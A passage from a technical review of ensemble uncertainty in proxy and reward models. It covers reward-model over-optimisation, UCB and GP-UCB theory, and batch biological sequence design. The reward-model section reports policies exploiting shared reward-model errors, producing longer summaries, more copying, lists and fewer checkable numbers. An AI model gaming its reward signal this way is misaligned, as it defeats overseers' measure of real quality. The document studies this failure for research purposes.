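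Rentschler and Roberts then returned to a single evaluator and included the correct answer in its instructions for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the answer for 10% of problems, and declined only slightly at 1%. Supplying a few correct answers helped more than adding three evaluators, although the comparison covers only one policy and one dataset.

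### Reward models that agree until the policy changes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues separated the effect of shared pretraining from that of shared preference data. They fine-tuned five pretrained models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using five seeds per model. This gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that the source article supports. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels on individual examples instead of pairwise choices.

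On held-out data the 25 models looked interchangeable. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Differences appeared when one reward model chose the best of n summaries and the others scored its choice:

| Summaries per post | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
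|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The gaps between columns grow with the amount of selection. With 64 summaries to choose from, models with the same pretraining scored the winner 0.25 lower than the model that chose it, and models with different pretraining scored it 0.53 lower. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore reveal about half as much discrepancy as one that varies the pretraining. Two models with different pretraining picked the same winner from the 64 summaries 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning also reduced the agreement between reward models, especially with a weak KL penalty.

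Eisenstein and colleagues then optimised against ensembles of five reward models and evaluated the results with a larger reward model. In best-of-64 sampling, summaries of Reddit posts chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the unoptimised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%.

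Reinforcement learning applied more optimisation pressure, and no ensemble of the smallest reward models prevented over-optimisation. Reducing the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score from about −0.4 to −1.8 for single models. The score fell to −1.3 for the average of five fine-tuning seeds and to −0.8 for the average of five pretraining seeds. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors they shared. A general-purpose language model, prompted to compare the outputs, found more over-optimisation than the trained evaluator.

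Five changes in the policies' output showed what the ensembles had missed:

- Assistant replies in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that they copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also contained fewer numbers, which left less for the factual check to reject.

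Every ensemble member favoured these changes, so a score based on σ had little disagreement to act on. The errors seem to have different origins. In the labelled data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation exaggerated that preference. Lists, however, were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the reward models must have arrived at a similar mistake through the way they generalised. Different pretraining seeds did not prevent this, perhaps because all five models had the same architecture and the same kind of pretraining text.

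### Disagreement about harmless inputs

σ can also be large when the ensemble mean is accurate. In the first row of the table of shared and specific errors, the members' errors are independent and largely cancel, so σ is about twice the typical error of the mean. A penalty on disagreement could reject a good input there, and a bonus could lead to an oracle measurement of an input whose mean was already accurate.

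Other disagreements are real but irrelevant to the choice between answers. If two members score an answer −8 and −4 while both score a rival 3, their disagreement does not affect which answer has the higher mean. A large enough κ could still make the optimiser choose the poor answer. The maze experiments illustrate this problem, since the plain bonus led the collector to unfamiliar situations that had little to do with the expert's task.

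σ also doesn't show whether the proxy's estimate is too high or too low. Over-optimisation comes from inputs that the proxy overestimates, while an underestimate only hides a good option. An ensemble could rank absolute errors well and still give the same σ to an overestimated answer and an underestimated one.

### Ranking errors and estimating their size

An ensemble is calibrated if its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. For normal errors, μ ± σ should contain f(x) about 68% of the time, and μ ± 2σ about 95%. Calibration is separate from ranking. If every σ were ten times too small, the intervals would usually miss the true value, but the ranking of points by σ would be unchanged, and a κ ten times larger would correct the bonus or penalty.

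*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical case where the size of an ensemble's disagreement is arbitrary. Linear models start from random weights of scale α and are trained to fit the same data exactly. The variance of their predictions at a new input is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that the data leave undetermined. A Bayesian calculation with prior scale τ gives τ² times the same squared length. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, but its variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)², which depends on a training setting. If all members instead converge on one best fit, disagreement shrinks towards zero even when the data leave real uncertainty.

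Singh found that, in practice, disagreement ranked errors well but was a poor measure of their size. The robot world model with five heads predicts the movements of a four-legged robot, and its designers subtract disagreement from the reward. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps. Both tend to grow over a forecast, but disagreement ranked the errors better than the step number did. However, μ ± σ contained the true value only 4.6% of the time.

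No single multiplier would correct this. To reach 68% coverage, Singh had to multiply σ by 6.6 for one-step forecasts, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368. σ was too small partly because the released code fed every member the same averaged prediction at each step, so their forecasts could not drift apart. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps to 33%. A separate multiplier for each forecast length corrected the 68% interval but not the 95% interval, which contained the true value only 84% of the time at 100 steps. When Singh applied the method to other models and recordings they had not trained on, it restored calibration in only 72 of 180 checks.

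An optimiser that uses μ ± κσ weighs κσ against differences in μ, so σ must have the right scale as well as rank inputs correctly by error. If the required κ grows with distance from the data, a value chosen on familiar inputs will be too small on unfamiliar ones. A penalty would then be weakest, relative to the error, where the error is largest.

For reward models, *RewardUQ* checked the upper and lower bounds on choice probabilities. In two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the bounds' calibration error was below 0.01 for every method. This low error does not show that the bounds are informative, because the measure counts only bounds that fall on the wrong side of the observed frequency. Bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly without indicating which answer is better. The study's combined score, which also gives credit for confident correct predictions, improved less and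 less as the base models grew towards 32 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence in larger models, so increasing model size alone does not appear to solve the problem.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the labels. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that a pair on which people split 51 to 49 can receive the same label as a pair where 99% prefer the same response. It recommends recording the labeller's confidence and training with a scoring rule that preserves this information, such as the squared difference between the predicted and stated probabilities.

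### Testing an ensemble under optimisation pressure

In a convincing test, researchers would run the optimiser on the exact score they intended to use and collect the inputs it selected at increasing values of n or increasing distance from the initial policy. They would then measure f on those inputs and check whether σ was still larger where the proxy's error was larger. If the score subtracts σ, the optimiser will favour inputs where σ is too small, and a test on inputs chosen by the mean alone would miss them.

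The most important cases are inputs with a high μ, a low σ and an f far below μ. An overall correlation between σ and error can hide them, particularly if it pools answers to many prompts. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Eddie Landesberg of 5,000 prompts with four answers each, in which a model's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated its usefulness for choosing among the four. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Such differences could also inflate the correlation between σ and error, so it is better to calculate it within each prompt.

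A test of whether ensemble disagreement predicts proxy error needs an oracle that was not trained on the ensemble's data. Fresh human judgements or exact checks of correctness meet this condition, but a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons does not. The test should also compare the ensemble with signals that take less compute, such as the KL divergence or distance from the training data, because an ensemble that ranks errors no better than these is not worth the extra compute.

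Detecting rare failures also requires a large sample. Afrin and Shihab used measured pairs of answers to derive a formal limit on how far the chosen answer's score can exceed its true quality. With 80 pairs from the maths task, the limit was too loose to exclude anything, and they estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

The existing reward-model studies cover only parts of this test. Gleave and Irving compared disagreement with error on existing summaries, not on the output of a policy optimised against the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues did optimise policies and measured the quality of the results, but they did not report how well σ predicted the error of individual answers. Neither study shows how quickly the correlation between disagreement and error declines as a policy moves away from its reward models' training data.

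## What an upper-confidence bonus corrects and what it leaves uncorrected

An optimiser can use disagreement to decide what to measure next, even though disagreement is an imperfect guide to proxy error. The usual argument for adding κσ(x) to the score assumes that σ(x) reliably limits the error. Under that assumption, the search provably approaches the best input. Neural ensembles do not meet the assumption, so the proof helps explain the purpose of the bonus but does not guarantee that a search using such an ensemble will approach the best input.

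### From slot machines to Gaussian processes

The bonus comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and learns about each one only by playing it. Researchers measure success by regret, the total payout lost compared with always playing the best machine. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. They reached this rate by playing the machine with the highest upper confidence index. Their index was hard to compute, and Agrawal simplified it in 1995.

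Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this into a rule named UCB1. For payouts between 0 and 1, the gambler plays the machine with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / s),

where t is the number of plays on all machines and s the number on this one. At t = 1,000, the added term is 1.18 for a machine with 10 plays and 0.37 for one with 100. It also grows slowly with t, so a neglected machine eventually gets another try. If a machine pays Δ less than the best one on average, the expected number of times the gambler plays it in n plays is at most 8 ln n / Δ² plus a small constant. With two machines that pay 0.9 and 0.6, that is about 1,030 plays out of 100,000. With 0.9 and 0.8 it is about 9,200, because a smaller gap takes longer to detect.

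UCB1 learns about each machine separately, so it is no use when there are too many possible inputs to measure them all. *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs* (Auer, 2002) applied confidence bounds to rewards that are a linear function of known features, so that measuring one option also gives information about others. This improved the growth of regret over T trials from T^(3/4) to T^(1/2).

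In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) extended the idea to smooth functions of almost any shape. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. Given noisy measurements of f, exact formulas give a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input x. The variance formula is the one given earlier for very wide networks, with an extra term for measurement noise. Their algorithm, GP-UCB, measures f at the input that maximises μ(x) + κσ(x), updates μ and σ, and repeats. They observe that maximising μ alone tends to get stuck in shallow local optima, while maximising σ alone takes measurements in regions where f is plainly low.

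### The one-step guarantee

Suppose that |μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ κσ(x) for every input. Let x* be the input with the highest true value, and let xₜ be the input that maximises μ(x) + κσ(x). Three inequalities then connect them:

- f(x*) ≤ μ(x*) + κσ(x*), because the true value at x* cannot lie above the top of its interval.
- μ(x*) + κσ(x*) ≤ μ(xₜ) + κσ(xₜ), because xₜ has the highest upper-confidence score of all inputs, including x*.
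- μ(xₜ) + κσ(xₜ) ≤ f(xₜ) + 2κσ(xₜ), because μ(xₜ) can exceed f(xₜ) by at most κσ(xₜ).

Joining them and subtracting f(xₜ) gives

f(x*) − f(xₜ) ≤ 2κσ(xₜ).

So either xₜ is nearly as good as the best input, or σ(xₜ) is large and a measurement there will be informative.

The same steps for an optimiser that maximises μ alone give a bound of κσ(x*) + κσ(xₜ). Nobody knows where x* is, and if its mean is low, nobody will measure there, so σ(x*) can stay large indefinitely. The bonus replaces σ(x*) with the disagreement at the input that the oracle is about to measure. (Pessimism has a matching bound that depends only on σ(x*).)

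Without a measurement, the inequality still allows xₜ to be worse than the best input by up to 2κσ(xₜ).

### Why measuring shrinks the bound

For a single input with prior variance v and measurement noise of variance s², the variance after n measurements is

σ² = 1 / (1/v + n/s²).

With v = 1 and s² = 0.25, σ falls from 1 to 0.45 after one measurement, 0.24 after four and 0.12 after sixteen. Without noise, σ falls to zero after one measurement.

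This does not stop the optimiser from moving on to new inputs where σ is still large. Srinivas and colleagues deal with that by counting how much the measurements reveal about f. For T measurements, the information gained is

½ Σₜ log(1 + σ²(xₜ)/s²),

where each σ(xₜ) is the value just before the measurement at xₜ. A measurement at a doubtful input adds a large term. The total cannot exceed γ_T, the most that any T measurements could reveal, and for smooth functions γ_T grows slowly because each measurement also reduces the uncertainty at similar inputs. The optimiser therefore cannot keep finding inputs with a large σ. The average of f(x*) − f(xₜ) over T rounds is at most a constant times κ√(γ_T/T), which tends to zero, and the best input tried is at least as good as the average one.

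How soon this helps depends on the number of input dimensions, d. For a linear function, γ_T grows like d log T. For a common kernel that assumes very smooth functions, it grows like (log T)^(d+1), which exceeds a billion with ten dimensions and 1,000 measurements, so the theoretical rate is not useful at that scale. The theorem guarantees eventual success, but it offers no practical guarantee for a laboratory that can run only four batches.

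### Why a neural ensemble does not supply the interval

For a Gaussian process, the interval follows from the assumptions that f is a random draw from the process and that the noise is normal with a known variance. Under these assumptions, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so the chance that it lies more than κσ(x) from μ(x) is at most e^(−κ²/2). No comparable result relates the disagreement among an ordinary neural ensemble's members to the error of their mean.

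Part of the gap comes from the training data. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) points out that members trained on the same labels share the error caused by noise in those labels, so this error belongs to the shared part of the earlier split. On four simulated datasets, randomness in training caused 52 to 63% of a single network's variance and noisy labels caused the rest. The members' disagreement measures only the training part. Averaging five such networks would divide only that part by five, so noisy labels would account for 75 to 82% of the variance of the mean.

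*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, which appears to be the larger component. The two results are compatible, since training was also the larger component for one network in the four simulations. But the balance depends on the amount of data. In another simulation by Sluijterman and colleagues, label noise dominated with fewer than 5,000 training points, and many laboratory projects have fewer than that.

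To remedy this, they repeat the last 30% of each member's training on labels simulated from its own predictions, and add the resulting variation to the interval. This improved the intervals' coverage on seven of eight simulated datasets, but it did not help enough at inputs where all members had a large common bias. They warn against trusting such intervals where training data are sparse.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show how the disagreement term can fail to reflect bias at all. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is simple but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept all members from following the oscillations, so they made similar errors and σ stayed low. The bias instead raised each member's estimate of the noise in the data. A bonus based on disagreement would therefore have been small on the left, even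 though more measurements were needed there.

Even a Gaussian process loses its guarantee when its assumptions fail. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study the case where the closest function in the model's class differs from f by up to ε. Measurements reduce σ but not ε, so the interval eventually becomes too narrow. Their correction increases κ by ε√t/√λ, where λ is the model's assumed noise variance. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the increase is 1 at the hundredth measurement and 10 at the ten-thousandth. They also prove that a loss proportional to ε in each round is unavoidable in general. In practice, the search can settle in the wrong place. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) includes simulations in which the standard rule, applied to minimisation, had inaccurate intervals and missed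 the optimum.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) uses the term "value bonus" instead of "upper confidence bound" for its own ensemble method because it is unclear whether the bound is valid. For neural ensembles, "upper-confidence score" describes the form of the calculation and doesn't imply any particular level of confidence.

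### A worked example

Three proxies score three candidates. All figures use κ = 1 and the population standard deviation.

| Candidate | Members' scores | μ | σ | μ − σ | μ + σ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.016 | 0.684 | 0.716 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.227 | 0.423 | 0.877 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.737 | 0.90 |

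If no measurements will follow, the mean and the lower-confidence score both select A, which is worth 0.70. The upper-confidence score selects B, which is worth 0.30, because the bonus lifts B's overestimated score above A's.

Now let the oracle take a noiseless measurement of whichever candidate has the top score. Each measurement replaces that candidate's mean with its true value, sets its σ to zero and leaves the other candidates unchanged. The search stops when the oracle has already measured the top-scoring candidate.

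With the mean or the lower-confidence score, the oracle measures A and confirms 0.70. A still has the highest score, so the search ends there. With the upper-confidence score, the oracle measures B first and returns 0.30. C now has the highest score, 0.737 against 0.716 for A, and the oracle measures it at 0.90. No other candidate has a higher score, so the search ends with C, the best of the three.

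The bonus succeeded here even though its guarantee did not apply. The mean for B is 0.35 too high and the mean for C is 0.35 too low, and both errors are larger than κσ. The gap between C and B is 0.60, whereas the one-step bound would have limited it to 0.45. C was measured only because its upper-confidence score, though far below its true value, was slightly above A's.

Another candidate, D, has scores of 0.85, 0.86 and 0.84 and a true value of 0.10. Its mean is 0.85 and its σ is 0.008. The members agree almost perfectly, but they all overestimate D by about 0.75, so the error is shared.

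| Score | Choice without measuring | Order of measurements | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | D (0.10) | D, A | A (0.70) |
| Lower-confidence | D (0.10) | D, A | A (0.70) |
| Upper-confidence | B (0.30) | B, D, C | C (0.90) |

Subtracting σ does not protect against D, whose lower-confidence score is 0.842. The upper-confidence score avoids D at first only because B's larger bonus gives B a higher score. With any κ below about 0.91, it would select D as well. Covering D's error would require a κ of about 92, and the σ term would then far outweigh the means. Under all three scores, only the measurement exposes D's error.

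### Overestimates and underestimates

In the example, an optimiser that used the plain mean found out about D on its first measurement. In general, an overestimate does harm when it brings an input to the top of the ranking, and the oracle measures the top input next. As long as measurements continue and the proxy learns from them, measuring the top-scored candidates corrects harmful overestimates with or without a bonus.

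An underestimate, by contrast, keeps an input from being sent to the oracle, so the error persists. C was the best candidate, but when candidates were ranked by mean, its 0.55 kept it permanently behind A. The bonus led to C's discovery, but it also used one measurement on B, an overestimated candidate that the mean would never have ranked first.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for this kind of failure. Its greedy algorithm fits a function to all measurements so far and always picks the option that the fitted function ranks highest. The paper defines a decoy as a wrong function that gives the correct value for the option it ranks highest, although that option is not truly the best. Further measurements of the option agree with the wrong function, so the algorithm keeps picking it. A was such an option in the example above, because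 the proxies were right about A and wrong about C, and measuring A could not reveal the mistake.

For a finite set of possible functions, they prove that the greedy algorithm has some chance of getting stuck permanently if a decoy exists, and that it succeeds otherwise. Decoys exist for almost all the linear and polynomial functions they consider. But the proven minimum chance of failure can be very small, so the theorem does not show that greedy selection will usually fail in practice.

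They also identify a case where greedy selection does well. In a contextual problem, each round brings a new situation, and the best option depends on it. If the situations are varied enough and payouts are linear in known features, the greedy algorithm gathers sufficiently varied data without deliberate exploration. Each prompt to a language model is such a situation, so a bonus may add less there than in a search for a single best protein. However, the theorem does not cover reward models, which are far from linear.

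Pessimism does not help with underestimates. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a series of customers who choose between two products after seeing all earlier results. If every customer picks the product with the better average, there is a chance that nearly all of them will choose the worse one, and any degree of pessimism leaves a similar chance. Using an upper confidence bound protects against getting stuck on the worse product even if only a fraction q of customers do so, although the loss from exploring grows by a factor of 1/q. By analogy, a team could reserve part of each batch for candidates chosen with an upper-confidence bonus and choose the rest by their predicted mean.

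The example leaves out an effect that matters in real projects, which is that retraining a proxy on one measurement also changes its predictions for other inputs. If D scored well because of some feature that all ensemble members overvalue, measuring D could lower the scores of every candidate with that feature. Measuring A might raise the score of C without any bonus. The effect depends on how the proxy generalises, and retraining can also introduce new errors.

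Also, a laboratory that had already tested its top candidate would move on to the best untested one, and with only four candidates, it would reach C anyway. If thousands of candidates had mean scores between 0.55 and 0.70, C would come after all of them. The value of a bonus therefore depends on how the budget compares with the number of plausible candidates.

### Choosing κ

Theory sets κ high enough for every interval to hold at once. For N candidates and a permitted failure probability δ, the value that Srinivas and colleagues use in round t is

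κ = √(2 log(N t² π² / (6δ))).

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, κ is 4.4 in the first round and 6.9 in the thousandth. The formula depends on N because the optimiser can choose any candidate, including the one with the largest error. Its leading term, √(2 log N), is the approximation given earlier for the largest of N normal errors. If the candidates were all possible proteins of 50 amino acids, κ would start at about 17. That is overcautious, because the calculation ignores the fact that similar sequences have similar errors.

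Banihashem and colleagues show that intervals of a fixed width leave a permanent chance of abandoning the better option, though this chance shrinks roughly exponentially in κ². UCB1 avoids this because its bonus contains ln t, which grows over time. For a project with a handful of batches, that growth hardly matters, and the main decision is the initial size of κ.

The theoretical values of κ are usually too large for good performance. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing κ² by five, which lowers κ to between 2.0 and 3.1. Their version for functions that are smooth but not drawn from the assumed process is much more conservative. Its κ² includes the term 300γₜ log³(t/δ), so κ would exceed 170 even with γₜ = 1, t = 10 and δ = 0.1.

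The three-candidate example shows what changes as κ grows:

| κ | Order of measurements | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A (0.70) |
| 0.5 | B, A | A (0.70) |
| 1 | B, C | C (0.90) |
| 15 | B, C, A | C (0.90) |

A κ of 0.5 is the worst of these settings because it is large enough to waste a measurement on B but too small to reach C. With a κ of 15, the search checks A even though all ensemble members agree about it.

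Over a long search, setting κ too low can do more harm than setting it too high. When Auer and colleagues tuned the exploration settings of several bandit rules, settings that were too low made regret grow in proportion to the number of plays, while settings that were too high kept the growth logarithmic but multiplied it by a large constant. A high κ is therefore the better choice when measurements are plentiful. With a small budget, though, a high κ can use up the money before the search has concentrated on anything good.

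The scale of σ is arbitrary, so a team with an ensemble has to choose κ to suit it. One practical way is to compute |μ(x) − f(x)|/σ(x) for each input in the latest measured batch, using μ and σ from before the measurement. The ratios for B and C are 1.5 and 1.9, which suggests a κ of about 2. The ratio for D is 92. A few ratios that large indicate errors that the members share, and raising κ to cover them would make the optimiser rank candidates almost entirely by disagreement. It would be more sensible to use more varied members or a better proxy.

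Once measurements end and the team has to choose a candidate to use, unmeasured candidates should get no bonus for disagreement among the ensemble's models, whatever κ was before.

### Thompson sampling and expected improvement

Two other common rules use the same uncertainty without adding a multiple of σ. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of f at random and picks its best input. With an ensemble, the optimiser picks a member at random and measures the candidate for which that member predicts the highest value. In the three-candidate example, that is B for the first member, C for the second and A for the third, so each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being measured. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies Thompson sampling as probability matching, because it selects each option with the probability that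 the option is best under the model.

Thompson sampling needs no κ, and it suits laboratories that test in batches because different ensemble members can supply different candidates. However, it cannot select an input that every member scores below some other candidate, whereas a large enough κ can raise that input's upper-confidence score above the score any member gives it. Wahab and colleagues cite work suggesting that a large ensemble is important for Thompson sampling in reinforcement learning.

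Expected improvement starts from the best value measured so far, b, and asks how much an input would add on average:

EI(x) = average of max(f(x) − b, 0).

With an ensemble, expected improvement can be computed by averaging the members' predicted gains over b, counting any score below b as zero gain. Suppose the oracle has measured A, so b = 0.70. Only the first member scores B above b, by 0.25, which gives B an expected improvement of 0.083. Only the second member scores C above b, by 0.05, which gives C 0.017. The oracle would measure B next, with a result of 0.30, and then C. Because the rule counts only possible gains, disagreement among scores below b adds nothing. But if no member scores an input above b, its expected improvement is zero, even though all the scores could be too low. Averaging over a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) instead avoids this cutoff.

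Srinivas and colleagues compared expected improvement with GP-UCB in a search for the warmest of 46 temperature sensors. The two rules performed about equally well, and both clearly beat choosing by μ alone or σ alone. With a neural ensemble, neither expected improvement nor Thompson sampling avoids errors that the members share. In the four-candidate example, two of the three members rank D highest, so Thompson sampling would select it two times in three. If A had been measured at 0.70, D would also have the highest expected improvement, at 0.15.

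## Ensembles and bonuses in rounds of sequence design

The theory behind the upper-confidence score assumes that the proxy model is updated after each measurement. Laboratories that design DNA, proteins and peptides (short proteins) instead test tens to thousands of sequences at once and wait days or weeks for the results, so they have to design each batch with one fixed proxy.

### The batch loop

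Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, combined an ensemble, a bonus and a trained generator for this setting. Each round of their method has five steps:

1. Fit five neural networks to all the measurements so far.
2. Turn their mean and disagreement into a reward, R(x) = (μ(x) + 0.1σ(x))³.
3. Train a generator on this reward for 5,000 to 20,000 steps, with the ensemble frozen.
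4. Sample five times as many sequences as needed, keep those with the highest proxy scores, and send them to the oracle.
5. Add the results to the dataset and start again.

The generator is a GFlowNet, short for generative flow network. It builds a sequence one letter at a time and learns to produce each complete sequence x with probability P(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward of all possible sequences. Training reduces the squared gap

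(log Z + log P(x) − log R(x))²,

and the network learns Z along with the letter probabilities. If it produces a sequence more often than that sequence's share of the total reward, the gap is positive and training makes the sequence less likely.

Suppose only three sequences exist, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. An optimiser that maximises the score always returns the first. A GFlowNet trained on the plain scores returns them 50%, 44% and 6% of the time, and cubing the scores changes this to 59%, 41% and less than 0.1%. Cubing matters because, in real design problems, poor sequences vastly outnumber good ones and would otherwise fill most of the batch.

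Half of the sequences in each training step come from the measured dataset, which keeps the generator accurate near known sequences. On peptides, this share worked better than any other the team tried.

### Variety within a batch

A proxy that overestimates one sequence usually overestimates similar ones too. Suppose each family of similar sequences has a 30% chance of being a proxy error, in which case all its members fail in the laboratory, and that otherwise they all succeed. A batch of 100 sequences from one family then fails completely 30% of the time. If the batch instead has ten sequences from each of ten families, and the families' errors are independent, it fails completely about six times in a million. Both batches have 70 expected successes, but the varied one also provides training data on ten families instead of one. Variety does not protect against an error common to every family,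 such as overestimating longer sequences.

A batch made up of the sequences with the highest upper-confidence scores has little variety, because near-duplicates have similar scores. Choosing sequences this way also counts the same uncertainty several times. Under the earlier formula for a single noiseless measurement, a sequence with similarity 0.9 to a measured one keeps only 44% of its original σ. Once one of two such near-duplicates is in the batch, the other should therefore get less than half its original bonus, but a frozen ensemble gives it the full amount.

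The laboratory campaign in *Enhanced Sequence-Activity Mapping and Evolution of Artificial Metalloenzymes by Active Learning* dealt with this by selecting directly for variety. From the enzyme variants with the highest predicted activity, the team chose 720 whose descriptions were as dissimilar as possible, partly to guard against inaccurate top predictions.

Even when a search keeps sequences from many families, it still selects within each family. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies a search that divides sequences into cells by their characteristics and keeps the top scorer in each cell. If the proxy is unreliable, each cell tends to keep a sequence that the proxy overestimates. The paper's alternative scores a sequence partly by the probability that its true value exceeds a threshold,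 assuming that the value is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Disagreement, represented by σ, therefore acts as a bonus when μ is below the threshold and as a penalty when μ is above it. With a threshold of 1, for example, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the probability from 2% to 31% when μ = 0.8, but lowers it from 98% to 69% when μ = 1.2.

The full method improved performance by 14 to 37% over earlier methods of the same type. It also used a model pretrained on natural sequences to propose and score candidates, so the gain does not measure the effect of the uncertainty term alone.

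### What the uncertainty estimate added

Jain and colleagues compared a single network, a network with Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five on three tasks:

- For antimicrobial peptides, the method ran ten rounds of 1,000 sequences, starting from 7,830 labelled ones. The oracle was a learned classifier with a test accuracy of up to 89%.
- For TF-Bind-8, it designed one batch of 128 DNA sequences, each eight letters long, to bind a protein that regulates genes. The oracle was exact because earlier experiments had measured all possible sequences.
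- For GFP, it designed one batch of 128 variants of a jellyfish protein with 237 amino acids, to make it fluoresce more brightly. The oracle was a learned model.

The table gives the average oracle score of the best 100 peptides, or of the best 128 sequences for the other two tasks.

| Proxy | Score used | Peptides | TF-Bind-8 | GFP (before correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Prediction only | 0.909 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.786 ± 0.001 |
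| Dropout | Upper-confidence | 0.921 ± 0.004 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.825 ± 0.007 |
| Dropout | Expected improvement | 0.917 ± 0.002 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.838 ± 0.001 |
| Ensemble | Upper-confidence | 0.932 ± 0.002 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.853 ± 0.004 |
| Ensemble | Expected improvement | 0.928 ± 0.002 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.851 ± 0.003 |

If each ± figure is a standard deviation, the combined standard deviation for two results is the square root of the sum of the two squared figures. On peptides, the ensemble with the upper-confidence score beats the single network by 0.023, or 2.8 combined standard deviations. On TF-Bind-8 it leads by 0.03, or half a combined standard deviation, which is no evidence of a difference. With an ensemble, the upper-confidence score and expected improvement performed similarly.

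The GFP column is unreliable, although it appears to contain the clearest result, a lead of 16 combined standard deviations. After publication, Jain and colleagues found several problems with this task, including sensitivity to the proxy's initial conditions. They corrected the main result for the ensemble from about 0.85 to 0.05, but the comparison in their appendix still has the old values. They attribute the poor score to spurious peaks in the proxy, which was trained on a biased sample of variants of one protein.

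Even the comparison on peptides, the only task with repeated rounds, does not isolate the effect of the bonus, because the version without uncertainty used one network instead of five. Averaging five networks reduces the errors specific to each member, with or without a bonus. The comparison lacks a control with five networks and κ = 0. The bonus was also small, since at μ = 0.8 a disagreement of 0.1 makes the generator produce a sequence only about 4% more often.

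DynaPPO, an earlier method that trains a policy on the mean prediction of a varied ensemble, scored 0.938 on the peptides, slightly above the GFlowNet with the bonus. Its best peptides were much less varied, with an average distance of 12 between them, compared with 22 for the GFlowNet with the bonus. The uncertainty estimate had a clearer effect on variety than on the score. The GFlowNet with a single network reached an average distance of only 16.

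Performance on the other two tasks depended on how far the search had to move from its data. On GFP, a conservative proxy, which favours small changes to known sequences, scored 0.831, while the GFlowNet scored 0.05. On TF-Bind-8, also a single-round task, the GFlowNet led by 0.84 to 0.74. Its initial data covered half of all possible sequences, so even an optimistic search could not move far from a measured sequence.

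Learned oracles make these scores even less certain. In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) ranked 12 design methods on GFP with three learned oracles. GFlowNet active learning came first under one and tenth under the other two. When they retrained a single type of oracle with five random seeds, three different methods took first place. No sequence in the full GFP dataset has more than 15 mutations relative to the natural protein, but in the corrected results the GFlowNet's designs averaged a distance of about 32 from the nearest training sequence, so both the proxy and the oracle were extrapolating.

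### Policies trained on sampled proxies

*Designing Biological Sequences via Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (Feng, Nouri and colleagues, 2022) uses an ensemble of proxies both to generate candidate sequences and to choose which ones to test. Its method, MetaRLBO, trains many proxies on the measurements, with different starting weights or data samples. It then uses meta-reinforcement learning to find starting weights for a policy that can adapt to any one of these proxies in a few training steps. In each round, it samples 32 proxies, adapts a separate policy to each, and takes 64 sequences from every policy. The same 32 proxies then score all 2,048 candidates as an ensemble, and the oracle tests those with the highest upper-confidence scores.

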